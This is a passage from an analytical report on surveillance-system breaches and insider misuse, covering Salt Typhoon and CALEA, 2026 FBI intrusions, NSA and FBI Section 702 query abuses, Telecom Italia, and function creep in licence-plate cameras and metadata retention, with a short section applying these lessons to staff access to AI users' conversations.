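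So CALEA probably didn't let the hackers in, but it gave them more to find once they were inside. Patching routers and restricting logins would have made entry harder. Keeping wiretap records on a separate system, and deleting old ones as soon as the law allows, would limit what intruders could steal. But investigators may later need the old records to discover an illegal tap.

### The fight over carriers' security duties

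The FCC tried to make the first kind of repair compulsory. Its January 2025 ruling relied on a sentence in CALEA under which a carrier "shall ensure" that interceptions on its premises happen "only" with lawful authorisation and an employee's involvement. The commission reasoned that a carrier must therefore prevent every unauthorised interception. On this reading the duty covers foreign hackers, although Congress may have been thinking mainly of police officers who tap without a warrant.

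The ruling took effect at once. The commission said carriers were unlikely to meet the duty unless they changed default passwords, set a minimum password strength, required more than a password to log in and limited each employee's access to what the job needed. Leaving a known flaw unpatched would also appear to fall short, it said. Alongside the ruling, the commission proposed rules that would have made a much wider group of companies, including broadcasters and satellite operators, write and follow cybersecurity plans.

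In February 2025, three trade associations for the wireless, cable and broadband industries asked the commission to withdraw the ruling. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, opposed the request. The administration had changed by then, and on 20 November the commission voted to rescind both the ruling and the proposed rules. Chairman Brendan Carr and Commissioner Olivia Trusty approved the decision, and Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented (FCC, 2025).

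The majority argued mainly that the January ruling went beyond the statute. The CALEA provision at issue covers interceptions within a carrier's "switching premises", but the ruling applied it to the carrier's entire network. Courts have also held that to "intercept" a communication means to acquire it during transmission, so copying stored data does not count. The FCC also concluded that it could enforce CALEA only through rules adopted after public comment, whereas the earlier commission had issued its interpretation without seeking comment, five days before the change of administration.

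Someone who switches on a tap and listens has intercepted a call, but someone who copies last year's wiretap orders from a carrier's files has not, even if the copying does more damage to counterintelligence. If the majority read the statute correctly, this part of CALEA was never well suited to protecting stored target lists, and Congress would have to write another provision to do so.

The majority also argued that the ruling was bad security policy because it didn't specify which flaws carriers should fix first or which data was most at risk, and it applied to small and large companies alike. Some of the work would have duplicated what carriers were already doing. The trade associations said cooperation had helped. Some carriers quickly passed technical signs of the intrusion to federal agencies, which used them to help other carriers remove the hackers. The companies had also created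 a centre for sharing information about threats and a forum for their security chiefs.

In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published two days before the vote, Cantwell objected that the FCC was trusting the same companies that had failed to notice the hackers. She saw the January ruling as a sensible update to match how networks now work, and complained that the FCC was replacing it with nothing after heavy industry lobbying. She asked Carr for any assessment the FCC had made before repealing the ruling, any proof from the carriers that the hackers were gone, and evidence that cooperation was working.

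The majority seems right about the words "within its switching premises", which are hard to read as meaning a whole network. Its security argument is less convincing. The FCC acknowledged in the same order that the hackers had used known flaws and avoidable weaknesses, and the ruling it was withdrawing had told carriers to patch known flaws. That requirement addressed how the hackers got in, so it was relevant to the threat, though it may have been too vague to enforce well. The carriers say they are now patching faster voluntarily. If so, the rule would have demanded little extra from diligent carriers and mainly affected the others.

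A carrier's obligations also end when it hands over the data. The agency that receives the results of a wiretap or pen register keeps a copy on its own network, and no reading of CALEA would have made a phone company responsible for that copy.

### The FBI's copy

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal log entries on one of its systems. According to its notice to Congress, which the Associated Press obtained in early March, the system was unclassified but held sensitive material, including the results of pen registers and trap-and-trace orders, which record who contacts a phone. It also held personal information about people under investigation.

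The FBI said the intruders had come in through a third party. TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* quotes the notice as saying they did so by "leveraging a commercial Internet Service Provider’s vendor infrastructure". In its earlier ruling, the FCC had warned that outside vendors could be a way into carriers' networks. It's unclear whether the ruling would have prevented this breach, because the public reports don't identify the vendor or explain how its equipment was connected to the FBI's.

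Senior Justice Department officials decided on 23 March that the intrusion was a "major incident" under a 2014 law on the security of government computers, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The label obliges an agency to inform Congress. It signals that officials expected serious harm, but it doesn't measure how much data the intruders took, and forensic work was still under way when the officials made the decision.

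Other details come from people whom reporters did not name:

- Two people familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that the breach had exposed phone numbers, probably including those of people under surveillance.
- Sources identified the system as the Digital Collection System Network, according to The Record's *FBI investigating ‘suspicious activities’ on agency network following February incident*. This network is connected to the FBI's wiretaps as well as its pen registers, and supports both criminal and national security investigations.
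- Fox News (2026) reported that the intrusion involved FBI systems in the Virgin Islands and not at headquarters, and that China was responsible.

The Wall Street Journal also reported a suspected Chinese connection, but Nextgov/FCW could not confirm it independently. The attribution is plausible given what Salt Typhoon had looked for, but it is weaker than the official attribution of Salt Typhoon.

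It is also uncertain how much of the wiretapping system the intruders reached. Bloomberg Law's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) describes the affected networks as those the bureau uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. The parts of the notice that reporters have quoted mention pen register and trap-and-trace results, and nobody has publicly reported the theft of recorded calls. A foreign service trying to learn which of its agents the FBI is watching might not need the recordings. Anyone whose phone had a pen register on it was of interest to the FBI, and the results would include the numbers of that person's contacts. But the bureau presumably keeps its most secret counterintelligence work on classified systems, so an agent's absence from this data would be weak evidence that the FBI was not watching that agent.

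The log entries prompted someone to investigate, whereas in Athens the intruders were discovered because a text message went undelivered. But it isn't clear from the public reports how long the intruders in the FBI case had been inside before 17 February. A log that reveals a theft after the data has left can't get the list back, although it may help the FBI identify which investigations to treat as compromised.

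### Later breaches in 2026

Other agencies' investigative files were also at risk. In August a ransomware attack hit the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, which enforces federal gun laws. *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026) reported that the bureau called the attack a major incident and said the affected system held information about the targets of its investigations.

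In September a criminal group called ShinyHunters defaced the FBI's recruitment website and claimed to have stolen data on current and former employees and job applicants. News organisations confirmed that a sample of 5,000 agents' records was genuine, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI investigating alleged ShinyHunters breach of its jobs site*. The group said it would publish the rest unless the FBI withdrew a public warning about its methods. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance*, found that the exposed analysts included people working on China, Russia and electronic surveillance.

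Someone who has both a staff list of this kind and stolen phone records can look for an agent's number in the call records and see who was on the other end. Nobody has reported that any group has combined the two, but someone who bought the data stolen in September could do so. Andrew Brandt of the security firm Huntress told Greig that he worried more about the thieves selling the data to another criminal group or a government than about them publishing it. The police have since arrested several people in connection with the breach, and by 21 November the group had not leaked the data.

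The most recent breach involved a target list that police officers use every day. On 20 November, CNN and NBC reported that hackers had apparently got into the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's database for sharing records among local, state and federal police. ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026) says someone familiar with the matter confirmed to the Associated Press that the FBI was investigating. Greig called it the FBI's second cybersecurity incident of the year, but that count leaves out the February intrusion.

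According to *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk* (Sabin, 2026), the database covers wanted people, suspected terrorists, missing children, people under protection orders and stolen cars, among much else. A copy would serve a fugitive the way a list of tapped phones serves a spy. It could also harm people the system is supposed to protect, by helping someone find them.

An intruder who could change the records might do a different kind of damage by adding or deleting names, though there is no public evidence that this happened. Police must verify a database match with the agency that entered the record before acting on it, which might expose a false entry. This check would not catch a deleted warrant, because an officer who gets no match has nothing to verify.

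Sabin stresses that a breach of the database doesn't mean the hackers copied all of it. On 24 November the FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed an active investigation but would not discuss who was responsible or what information they had obtained (Starks, 2026, *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*).

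## Misuse by people with authorised access

An employee who misuses a monitoring system logs in with their own password and runs the same kind of search their colleagues run all day. The search is improper because of the reason for it, which a computer can't observe. An auditor has to work out that reason, usually by making the employee write one down and checking it against the case they were working on.

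Audit logs can fail as a check on misuse in four ways. The log may record a search without a reason, or the employee may enter a false reason. The log may be accurate but go unread. The software may also let employees run a search that leaves no entry, because its designers didn't think of that function as a search. The FBI has had some version of all four problems with one database.

### Twelve cases at the NSA

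In 2013 Senator Charles Grassley asked the NSA's inspector general how often staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance powers. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) reported 12 substantiated cases since the start of 2003, two open investigations and one more allegation under review. In at least eight of the 12 cases, the employee was looking into a spouse, a lover or a former partner.

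| How the case came to light | Cases | What the staff had done |
|---|---|---|
| Own admission or polygraph test | 5 | Three put phone numbers under surveillance, one looked up a girlfriend's call data, and one accessed two foreigners' communications |
| Review of audit logs | 4 | Searched for an ex-girlfriend, a wife, an intelligence target's relative, and phone numbers to practise a language |
| Report from an NSA compliance office | 1 | Searched repeatedly for a girlfriend's number |
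| A partner's suspicion | 1 | Put nine women's numbers under surveillance and listened to calls |
| Not stated | 1 | Targeted three foreign women |

Audits could catch misuse quickly. One serviceman searched for six of his ex-girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access, and a review of the logs caught him four days later. Another man listened to women's calls from about 1998 to 2003. His employers found out because one of the women told another government employee that she suspected he was listening. A third man admitted in 2011, before a polygraph test, to a search he had made in 2004.

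All four cases that log reviews uncovered were searches of data the NSA already held. Four other employees added new phone numbers to the target list, and those cases came to light because the employee admitted it or a partner became suspicious. Timing may explain some of this, since three of the four dated from 2004 or earlier and the log reviews' discoveries all came later. But in the fourth case, in 2011, an employee was still able to add the numbers of her boyfriend and other foreigners, to make sure she wasn't talking to "shady characters". She revealed it herself during an investigation into something else. Eight cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that auditors should check additions to a target list as carefully as searches.

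One technical control held. The man who looked up his foreign girlfriend in 2004 also tried to look up his own home number, but the system blocked the search because the number belonged to an American.

Few of the staff faced serious punishment. Seven of the nine civilians resigned or retired before their agency disciplined them, and the three military members lost rank, pay or access. The inspector general's letter mentions six referrals to the Justice Department but only one resulting decision, which was not to prosecute.

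Five of the 12 cases emerged only because the employee confessed or took a polygraph, so there were probably others whose culprits did neither.

### Telecom Italia's security department

The NSA staff acted alone and in secret. At Telecom Italia, Italy's largest phone company, the people compiling illegal files worked for the department that was supposed to prevent such abuse. Giuliano Tavaroli ran security for both Telecom Italia and the tyre maker Pirelli, and the "Tiger team" under him operated as a parallel unit.

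A Milan court convicted seven people about seven years after the investigation, the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano reported. The longest sentence the article mentions, seven and a half years, went to Marco Bernardini, a former member of the domestic intelligence service. Emanuele Cipriani, a private investigator, received five and a half years. Tavaroli had already accepted a plea deal of four years and two months. The court ordered the defendants and the companies to pay €12 million to the people the team had spied on. It also treated Telecom Italia as a victim and ordered the defendants to pay it a provisional €10 million.

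Telecom Italia's claim to be a victim is disputed. Telecom Italia (2008) called itself the damaged party when prosecutors finished their investigation, but Mariolina Panasiti, a judge in a related proceeding, found that Telecom and Pirelli had known about the spying. Blitz Quotidiano reported that, in her view, the spying tended to benefit whoever controlled the company at the time rather than the company itself. It also reported that Italy's highest court later upheld her decision to clear Cipriani and Marco Mancini, a former deputy head of military intelligence, of misappropriation against the two companies.

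None of this shows that Telecom's former chairman, Marco Tronchetti Provera, ordered the files. He stood trial on a narrower charge of receiving stolen goods, over data that Tavaroli's team had obtained by hacking the investigation firm Kroll. A Milan appeals court acquitted him in November 2018, after the highest court had thrown out two earlier acquittals. ANSA's *Kroll case* (2018) says he had declined to let the case expire because he wanted to clear his name.

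The affair doesn't appear to have depended on court-ordered wiretaps. In testimony to the Italian parliament, published by Astrid (2006), Telecom said it only connected tapped lines to numbers chosen by prosecutors and had no way to leak the conversations. Even if that is true, a phone company's staff can see who called whom. In a separate case in Naples, the police arrested two employees of the Telecom office that handled requests from the courts, along with a guard. They were accused of illegally extracting data that included customers' call records.

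Blitz Quotidiano reported that Telecom's own security department helped the police in the Naples case. Internal controls are meant to work this way, but they depend on honest investigators. When the security department is compiling the files, an employee who reports the misuse to security is reporting it to the people responsible.

### How the FBI's search tool invited improper searches

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American providers without a separate court order for each target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the general rules once a year. When a targeted foreigner writes to an American, the agencies collect the American's messages too.

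The FBI receives the data for a small share of targets, about 3% in 2025. Its staff may search that data for an American's name, phone number or email address, but only to find foreign intelligence. They need specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and must design it to avoid retrieving other material unnecessarily. Until 2024 they could also search for evidence of ordinary crimes.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) sets out the history of these searches. The Justice Department's National Security Division, which audits them, found few problems until about 2016, when improper searches began to increase. Many staff misunderstood the rules. The software also searched Section 702 data by default, because the FBI feared missing a threat, so some staff searched the data without realising it. A batch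 tool let them run many searches under one justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations. The CIA and the NSA made staff explain in writing why they were searching for an American, but the FBI did not. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

The FBI's first remedy, in 2019, was to ask staff for a reason before showing them the search results. Staff could choose the reason from a menu, so the log gave little indication of what they had been thinking. The court doubted that such a choice amounted to a written statement of facts. The violations continued, and in 2020 and 2021 auditors found improper searches for members of Congress, people arrested during the 2020 protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional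 campaign.

Later changes went further.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June to August 2021 | The search tools leave out Section 702 data unless the user chooses to include it |
| June 2021 | An FBI lawyer must approve batches of 100 or more searches, extended in 2023 to all batches |
| Autumn 2021 | Users must write the reason in their own words |
| March 2022 | The deputy director must approve searches for politicians and journalists |
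| June 2023 | Repeated negligence brings escalating penalties |
| September 2023 | Users must write the reason before running the search |
| April 2024 | A new law requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every search for an American, and the Justice Department to audit them all |

The September 2023 change closed a loophole that some staff had used to open their search results without entering a reason.

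### What the yearly counts show

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes the number of FBI searches for Americans, a category that includes permanent residents and some organisations. The inspector general's review reproduces the figures up to 2024, and ODNI (2026) gives the latest.

| Twelve months ending in November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
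| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

A change in counting explains very little of the drop. From its 2022 figures onwards, the FBI counted each search term once, however often staff used it. The Wikipedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* reports that, under the older method, searches fell from about 3.4 million in 2021 to 204,000 in 2022. That is a 94% fall, compared with 96% in the table.

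The choice of starting year matters more, because batch searches in one investigation, into foreign hackers attacking American infrastructure, caused most of the jump in 2021. The fall from 2020 to 2022 was 86%. Batches also inflate the totals because the FBI counts all 50 terms in a batch as searches for Americans if only one of them concerns an American. When staff stopped running large batches, the official count therefore fell faster than the number of Americans they were searching for.

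Even with these allowances, the decline is real and very large. The surveillance court thought the changed default was the only apparent explanation for the sharp fall in late 2021. That probably overstates the default's effect, because the FBI began requiring approval for large batches at about the same time. The court also compared the figures with a period earlier in 2021 that may have included the hacking investigation. The inspector general agreed that the default had a major effect but did not try to measure each reform separately.

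Staff may be avoiding legitimate searches, so a lower count doesn't necessarily mean less misuse. Officials told the inspector general that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of "FISA jail", the staff's nickname for the penalties, might be putting people off. Some worried that the FBI would miss threats as a result. Nobody has properly studied the reasons, and none of the staff interviewed said they were personally reluctant to search.

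The error rate is better evidence. Of the searches that auditors reviewed, about 9.4% failed the legal standard in 2021 and 3.1% in 2022. In the year after the April 2024 law, auditors checked all 9,089 searches that staff had labelled as concerning Americans, this time counting repeats, and 68 (0.7%) failed. Of these, 37 had typing errors, 13 omitted a filter or were broader than the approved search, and 18 were run without enough facts to justify them. Later figures are similar. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, reports 98.9% overall compliance, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that the federal privacy oversight board found 98.5%.

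### Searches missing from the log

These rates cover only the searches that the FBI logged and labelled correctly. Auditors sampled searches labelled as concerning foreigners and found that about 0.6% were for Americans. One employee had used the wrong label to see the results without writing a reason.

A more serious gap came to light in August 2024. The FBI's main search system had a filter that listed everyone who had communicated with a target and let staff pick out one person's messages. The auditors decided using the filter counted as a search, but the system had kept no record of its use. They thought most of the filtering would have met the legal standard because it narrowed an earlier search. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, then restored it with logging and the usual prompts.

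That may not have solved the problem. In 2026 the surveillance court ordered agencies to re-engineer their filter tools, according to The American Prospect (2026), which cites The New York Times. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, concludes that the 2025 counts are incomplete, based on press reports that the FBI had been using another, similar tool and that the NSA and CIA had such tools too. The court's opinion was still classified in May 2026, so the size of the gap isn't publicly known. Hundreds of thousands of searches a year would have to be missing to cancel the decline since 2020, but a couple of thousand could reverse the apparent rise between 2024 and 2025.

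The auditors have no direct access to the search system. They work from logs that the FBI sends them each week, and sometimes watch staff using the system, which has helped them notice functions that break the rules. They now read every log entry, but this can't reveal a search that the system never recorded. Tamper-resistant logs wouldn't help either, since they protect only the entries that exist.

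The FBI also keeps no record of the requests its deputy director turns down. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, told the inspector general that he had rejected several sensitive searches, and another witness remembered two or three. Such refusals would be some of the best evidence that the approval rule has held, but the FBI couldn't produce any examples. The inspector general recommended recording them. The FBI replied that this would take resources without further protecting privacy, but it overlooked that the records would help anyone trying to check whether the rule works.

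### The law in late 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it, but the surveillance continues. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the court had approved another year of collection in March, and that this approval lasts until 17 March 2027. In November the heads of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, while privacy advocates want a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' data. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that whether the defence bill would include it was still undecided on 18 November.

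The rules on searches are also part of the procedures that the court approves each year, so they presumably remain in force until March. But the 2024 law set the duty to audit every search for an American to end by 20 April 2026. The inspector general had urged the Justice Department to continue the audits regardless. The low error rates come from a period when staff knew that someone would check every such search, and they may rise if the audits stop.

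### Staff who read AI conversations

When a misuse detector flags a conversation, an AI company may ask an employee or contractor to read it. The NSA and FBI staff were authorised too, so what people can look for matters more than who has access. A reviewer who receives flagged conversations from a queue, without the users' names, would find it hard to spy on an ex-partner, but an engineer or investigator who can search by name or email address could do it in seconds.

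The FBI's experience suggests starting with the default settings of internal search tools. These could leave out customers' conversations unless an employee deliberately includes them, and require a written reason before showing any results. Searches for a named person, or across many accounts at once, could require a second person's approval. The company would also have to decide what counts as access. An employee who asks an internal AI model to summarise a customer's chats may learn everything important without opening any of them, much as FBI staff could read a person's messages through an unlogged filter, so the log should record the summary as a search.

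Somebody outside the review team should read the log, and the Telecom Italia case shows why that person shouldn't report to the head of security. Auditors should also check who adds accounts or categories to the detector's target list, because log reviews at the NSA caught improper searches but none of the known cases of improper targeting. Under stricter controls, however, reviewers who fear punishment for honest mistakes may stop opening conversations they ought to read.

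Outsiders know about the NSA and FBI cases largely because a senator, a court and inspectors general demanded answers. The law that produced the FBI's yearly counts doesn't require AI companies to publish anything similar. A company could still report how many conversations its staff and contractors read, how often they did so without a valid reason, and how it discovered those cases.

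## Widening the permitted uses by law and policy

Unlike the NSA employees who looked up their girlfriends, people who use a monitoring system for a new purpose may be following the rules, because a legislature, an agency or a customer has changed what the rules allow. An auditor who checks each search against the current mandate will then find nothing wrong. Much of the pressure for these changes comes from cost, since extending an existing system is far cheaper than building a new one.

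### Why extra uses look cheap

Suppose a system costs 100 to build and its original job justifies the expense. Someone then proposes a second use with a benefit of 5. That benefit could never have justified building the system, but the system already exists, and the second use adds only 1 to its costs, perhaps for a few logins and some training. The net gain is 4, so a sensible official approves it. The same reasoning applies to later uses.

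The sum leaves out the people whose data the system holds. Suppose each extra use does them 1 unit of harm, and each pair of extra uses adds 2 more, because two bodies with access can combine what they learn and repeat each other's mistakes. Ten extra uses make 45 pairs, so the pairs add 90 units of harm to the 10 from the individual uses.

| Extra uses | Gain after costs | Harm, judging each use alone | Actual harm | Actual result |
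|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | +3 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 | +4 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 | +3 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 25 | −5 |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 100 | −60 |

An official who looks at the tenth use alone sees a gain of 4 and a harm of 1, and approves it. If ten officials each reason this way, the harms they count add up to 10, but the people in the data suffer a harm of 100. No official counts the other 90, because no single decision caused it.

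The best number of extra uses in this example is two, so the argument doesn't favour banning them all. The argument also depends on the harms compounding, because if they only added up, all ten uses would be worth having. The table shows one simple way function creep, as Koops defines it, could happen. But an official who answers to the agency that wants a use, and not to the people in the data, can fail to count even harms that only add up.

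The same is true of the costs of an AI company's usage log. The company has already paid to store the conversations, so anyone who later finds a reason to search them can do so at almost no extra cost.

### Checking where schoolchildren live

In February 2008, Poole Borough Council in southern England suspected Jenny Paton and her partner of lying about their address to get a child into a popular primary school. The council secretly watched the couple, their car and their three children, aged 3 to 10, for three weeks. Panopticon's *Landmark IPT Decision on Local Authority’s Use of RIPA* says the council also went through the family's rubbish.

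The council relied on the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA), which lets public bodies carry out covert surveillance for purposes such as preventing or detecting crime. The council, not Parliament, extended the act to school admissions by treating a doubtful application form as a proper reason for surveillance. It told the family only after the surveillance had ended.

Paton complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance by public bodies. In *Ms. Jenny Paton and others vs. Poole Borough Council* (2010), the tribunal ruled the surveillance unlawful. It found that the council wanted to learn whether the family lived in the catchment area and, if not, to keep the child out of the school. The application for surveillance had named no specific crime.

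Poole apologised and said it would stop using these powers for school places, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Local authority loses school catchment surveillance case*. The ruling was the first the tribunal had published on a council's use of them, as the Law Gazette noted, so councils had gone ten years without a published decision on the limits of those powers. UK Human Rights Blog's *Spying on school parents was unlawful and breach of human rights* (2010) warned that even this ruling might not stop councils from watching families for similar reasons.

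School police in Buford, Georgia, have since used licence-plate cameras in much the same way, to check pupils' addresses. The digital rights group EFF found that they ran more than 375 such searches between January 2025 and March 2026, over half of all their plate searches. The district has about 6,000 pupils. A spokesperson said the searches protected the school system for families who really live in the district.

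Poole had to watch a family for three weeks, whereas an officer in Buford only had to type in a number plate because the cameras had already recorded the car. Some of the searches covered more than 5,800 camera networks across the country, far more than needed to find out where a child lives.

The police in Delhi Township, Ohio, gave EFF a better defence of their 35 searches. They said they had searched only when they suspected a false declaration, which the school's form warned could be a felony. If so, they were investigating a possible crime, but they did not say what evidence an officer needed before searching.

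### Australia's retained phone and internet records

Australian law makes phone and internet companies store certain metadata, meaning records about communications but not their content, for two years. The scheme authorises access by the domestic security service, ASIO, and a list of law enforcement agencies. But section 280(1)(b) of the Telecommunications Act 1997, which predates the scheme, lets a company disclose records when another law requires or authorises it. Bodies not on the list used their own legal powers to demand data through that provision.

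More than 100 Australian bodies used a loophole to access telecommunications metadata, including councils, environmental authorities and the animal welfare charity RSPCA, according to iTnews' *PJCIS slams loophole used by councils, others for telco metadata access*. Communications Alliance, the industry's own association, gives a lower figure of more than 80 state bodies in *Government Must Support Security Committee Recommendations and Repair the Data Retention Regime* (2020), and says they needed no warrant.

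Councils gained access to the stored data without anyone voting to give it to them. In 2015, Parliament created a large store of records and listed who could use it, but left the older provision in place. In a speech, the MP Andrew Hastie (2020) quoted a parliamentary committee's explanation that a wide range of agencies could access the records after the two-year retention period if the company still had them. Both laws were public, but councils' use of them became widely known only in 2018, when Communications Alliance disclosed it, as InnovationAus reports.

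In October 2020 the committee recommended repealing the provision and allowing access through a single statute "and through no other legal mechanism", as quoted by Gizmodo Australia. The government agreed in principle almost two and a half years later, after a change of government, according to iTnews' *Gov to close long-running telco metadata loophole*. Although councils had gained access without a new law, the government promised a bill to repeal and replace the provision to keep them out.

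### What counted as "relevant" under Section 215

Section 215 of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act let the FBI obtain a company's records if they were relevant to an investigation. From 2006 the NSA used it to collect nearly all the call records of certain American phone companies. The records showed who called whom, but not what they said. Government lawyers argued that terrorists' calls were hidden among everyone else's, so the whole collection was relevant. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted this argument in secret and renewed its order about every 90 days. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders.

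The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the programme and rejected that interpretation in January 2014. In passages reproduced by Techdirt (2014), the board said the interpretation made essentially all phone records relevant to essentially all terrorism investigations. The interpretation also weakened the statute's ban on the FBI obtaining records for a "threat assessment", a preliminary stage of inquiry, because that ban means little if the government already holds everyone's records for other investigations.

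The board found no bad faith, according to extracts on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2014). It attributed the programme's violations of court rules to its technical complexity and vast scope, and accepted that officials were trying to stop terrorism. That makes the case more worrying as a precedent, because well-meaning lawyers and judges reinterpreted a power to request particular records as a power to collect almost all of them, without any change to the statute's text.

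Despite the programme's size, the board could not identify one case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

### Licence-plate cameras and immigration enforcement

A licence-plate reader photographs every passing car and stores the plate number, time and place. Police can combine records from many cameras to reconstruct a car's movements over days or weeks (Seets, *What We Know*, 2026). Vendors sold the cameras to American towns to catch car thieves and find missing people (Institute for Justice, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse*, 2026). The leading vendor, Flock Safety, says it has more than 120,000 cameras in the United States.

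Each police department that uses Flock chooses who else may search its data. One option, National Lookup, opens the data to thousands of other agencies in return for access to theirs. Flock told Senator Ron Wyden that 75% of its police customers had opted in, according to The Bulwark's *The Next Frontier of the Deportation Wars*.

Washington state restricts local police from helping with civil immigration enforcement. Researchers at the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) used public records requests to find out whether immigration agencies were getting the data anyway. UWCHR's *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) describes three ways in which they were:

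- At least eight local agencies had, at some point in 2025, switched on direct sharing with the US Border Patrol.
- Border Patrol searched the data of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorised it.
- Some local officers ran searches for federal agents. On 23 May 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office made two searches across 89 networks and gave the reason as "ICE", the initials of Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

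It is unclear who widened the mandate for the ten departments. They may have turned on National Lookup without realising that it included Border Patrol. Flock had also been running a pilot programme with Border Patrol's parent agency, and acknowledged this only after journalists in Colorado found the searches. If the departments turned on National Lookup, this was repurposing with careless consent. Otherwise it was closer to capture, because an outside agency gained access without the owners' permission.

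Sharing data across state lines also lets police in one state use it for purposes that another state forbids. Reason, citing an investigation by 404 Media, reported that records from Danville, Illinois, showed more than 4,000 immigration-related searches by police around the country between June 2024 and May 2025, even though Illinois law prohibits using the data that way. In May 2025 a Texas officer looking for a woman who had given herself an abortion searched cameras nationwide, including some in Washington state, where abortion is legal.

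Counts like these depend on what officers type in the reason field, so they can be too low or too high. They miss an immigration search if the officer writes only "investigation". But when EFF asked police in Davidson, North Carolina, about a search marked "Employment Background", the chief said the investigator had chosen his words badly and was looking into a possible breach of a protective order.

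Some of this cooperation is legal and open. ICE has signed agreements with state and local police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026). Stanley (2025) notes in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* that ICE was already using plate data from a rival to Flock's system by 2019.

ICE can also influence which cars the cameras flag without searching the camera data. Police commonly let Flock compare passing plates with lists from the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database. Only ICE can add entries to one of these lists, called "Immigration Violator". EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) found that police in Sparks forbid using the cameras for immigration enforcement but still check plates against ICE's list. Flock says that a match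 alerts the local police and not ICE. Even so, an officer who stops a car because of a match is acting on an entry that ICE made.

### What has limited the plate searches

Some Washington police departments seem to have avoided these searches by sharing only within the state. UWCHR found no Border Patrol or other immigration searches in the records of the Olympia and Mount Vernon police, although Border Patrol was searching thousands of networks at a time. UWCHR also includes the Kittitas County Sheriff's Office in this group, but the evidence there is weaker. UWCHR had only one month of that office's search records, and its own table lists the office as sharing out of state.

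The departments' sharing lists do not reliably show who can search their data. Renton's and Prosser's lists showed no organisations outside the state, yet Border Patrol searched both departments' data. The lists probably show only one-to-one arrangements and leave out National Lookup, so a police chief could read one and wrongly conclude that outsiders had no access.

Flock responded to the 2025 disclosures by separating federal users from its statewide and national searches, and it has tried to restrict searches that mention immigration. Neither step stops a local officer from searching as a favour to federal agents and entering a different reason. *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the practice was growing, and quoted an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who had seen "hehehe" and "LOL" entered as reasons.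 Flock announced in August that it would require case codes for searches and automatically suspend users whose activity looks abnormal (Watford, 2026). A case code would at least give an auditor something to check. Flock also plans to recommend that police delete data after seven days instead of 30.

Some states have begun to narrow the permitted uses by law. In March 2026 Washington prohibited immigration uses of plate readers, limited the cameras to felonies and gross misdemeanours, and required deletion after 21 days, according to a news report summarised in *Articles & Evidence* by the campaign website Stop Flock. New York banned formal and informal cooperation with ICE from 25 August. The campaign group S.T.O.P. warns that New York's attorney general can act only on the searches she can see, and that officers there have already given vague reasons for searches or none. Research cited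 by UWCHR supports this warning, suggesting that police regularly break earlier plate-reader laws in California, Virginia and Illinois.

### Telling legitimate widening from abuse

A rule against every new use would be hard to defend. If a camera bought to find stolen cars photographed a murderer leaving the scene, few residents would want the police to ignore the picture. Voters may also want local police to help enforce immigration law, and in many places they have elected people who promised it. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) gives supporters' main argument that the cameras help police catch criminals quickly and make cities safer.

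Four tests can help separate a legitimate change from an abuse. Did someone with the authority to do so announce the new use before it began? Are its limits specific enough for an auditor to identify what falls outside them? Has anyone measured the benefit? Can the public reverse the decision?

| Case | Open decision | Clear limits | Measured benefit | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poole | No | The act had limits, which the council exceeded | At most one school place | Quick, after the ruling |
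| Australia | Public laws, but little-known use | A list that an older law bypassed | Too little reporting to tell | Promised in 2023 |
| Section 215 | No | One word, stretched until it excluded very little | Minimal, according to the board | After nine years |
| Plate cameras | Varies by place | Often only a free-text reason | Disputed | Some cities and states |

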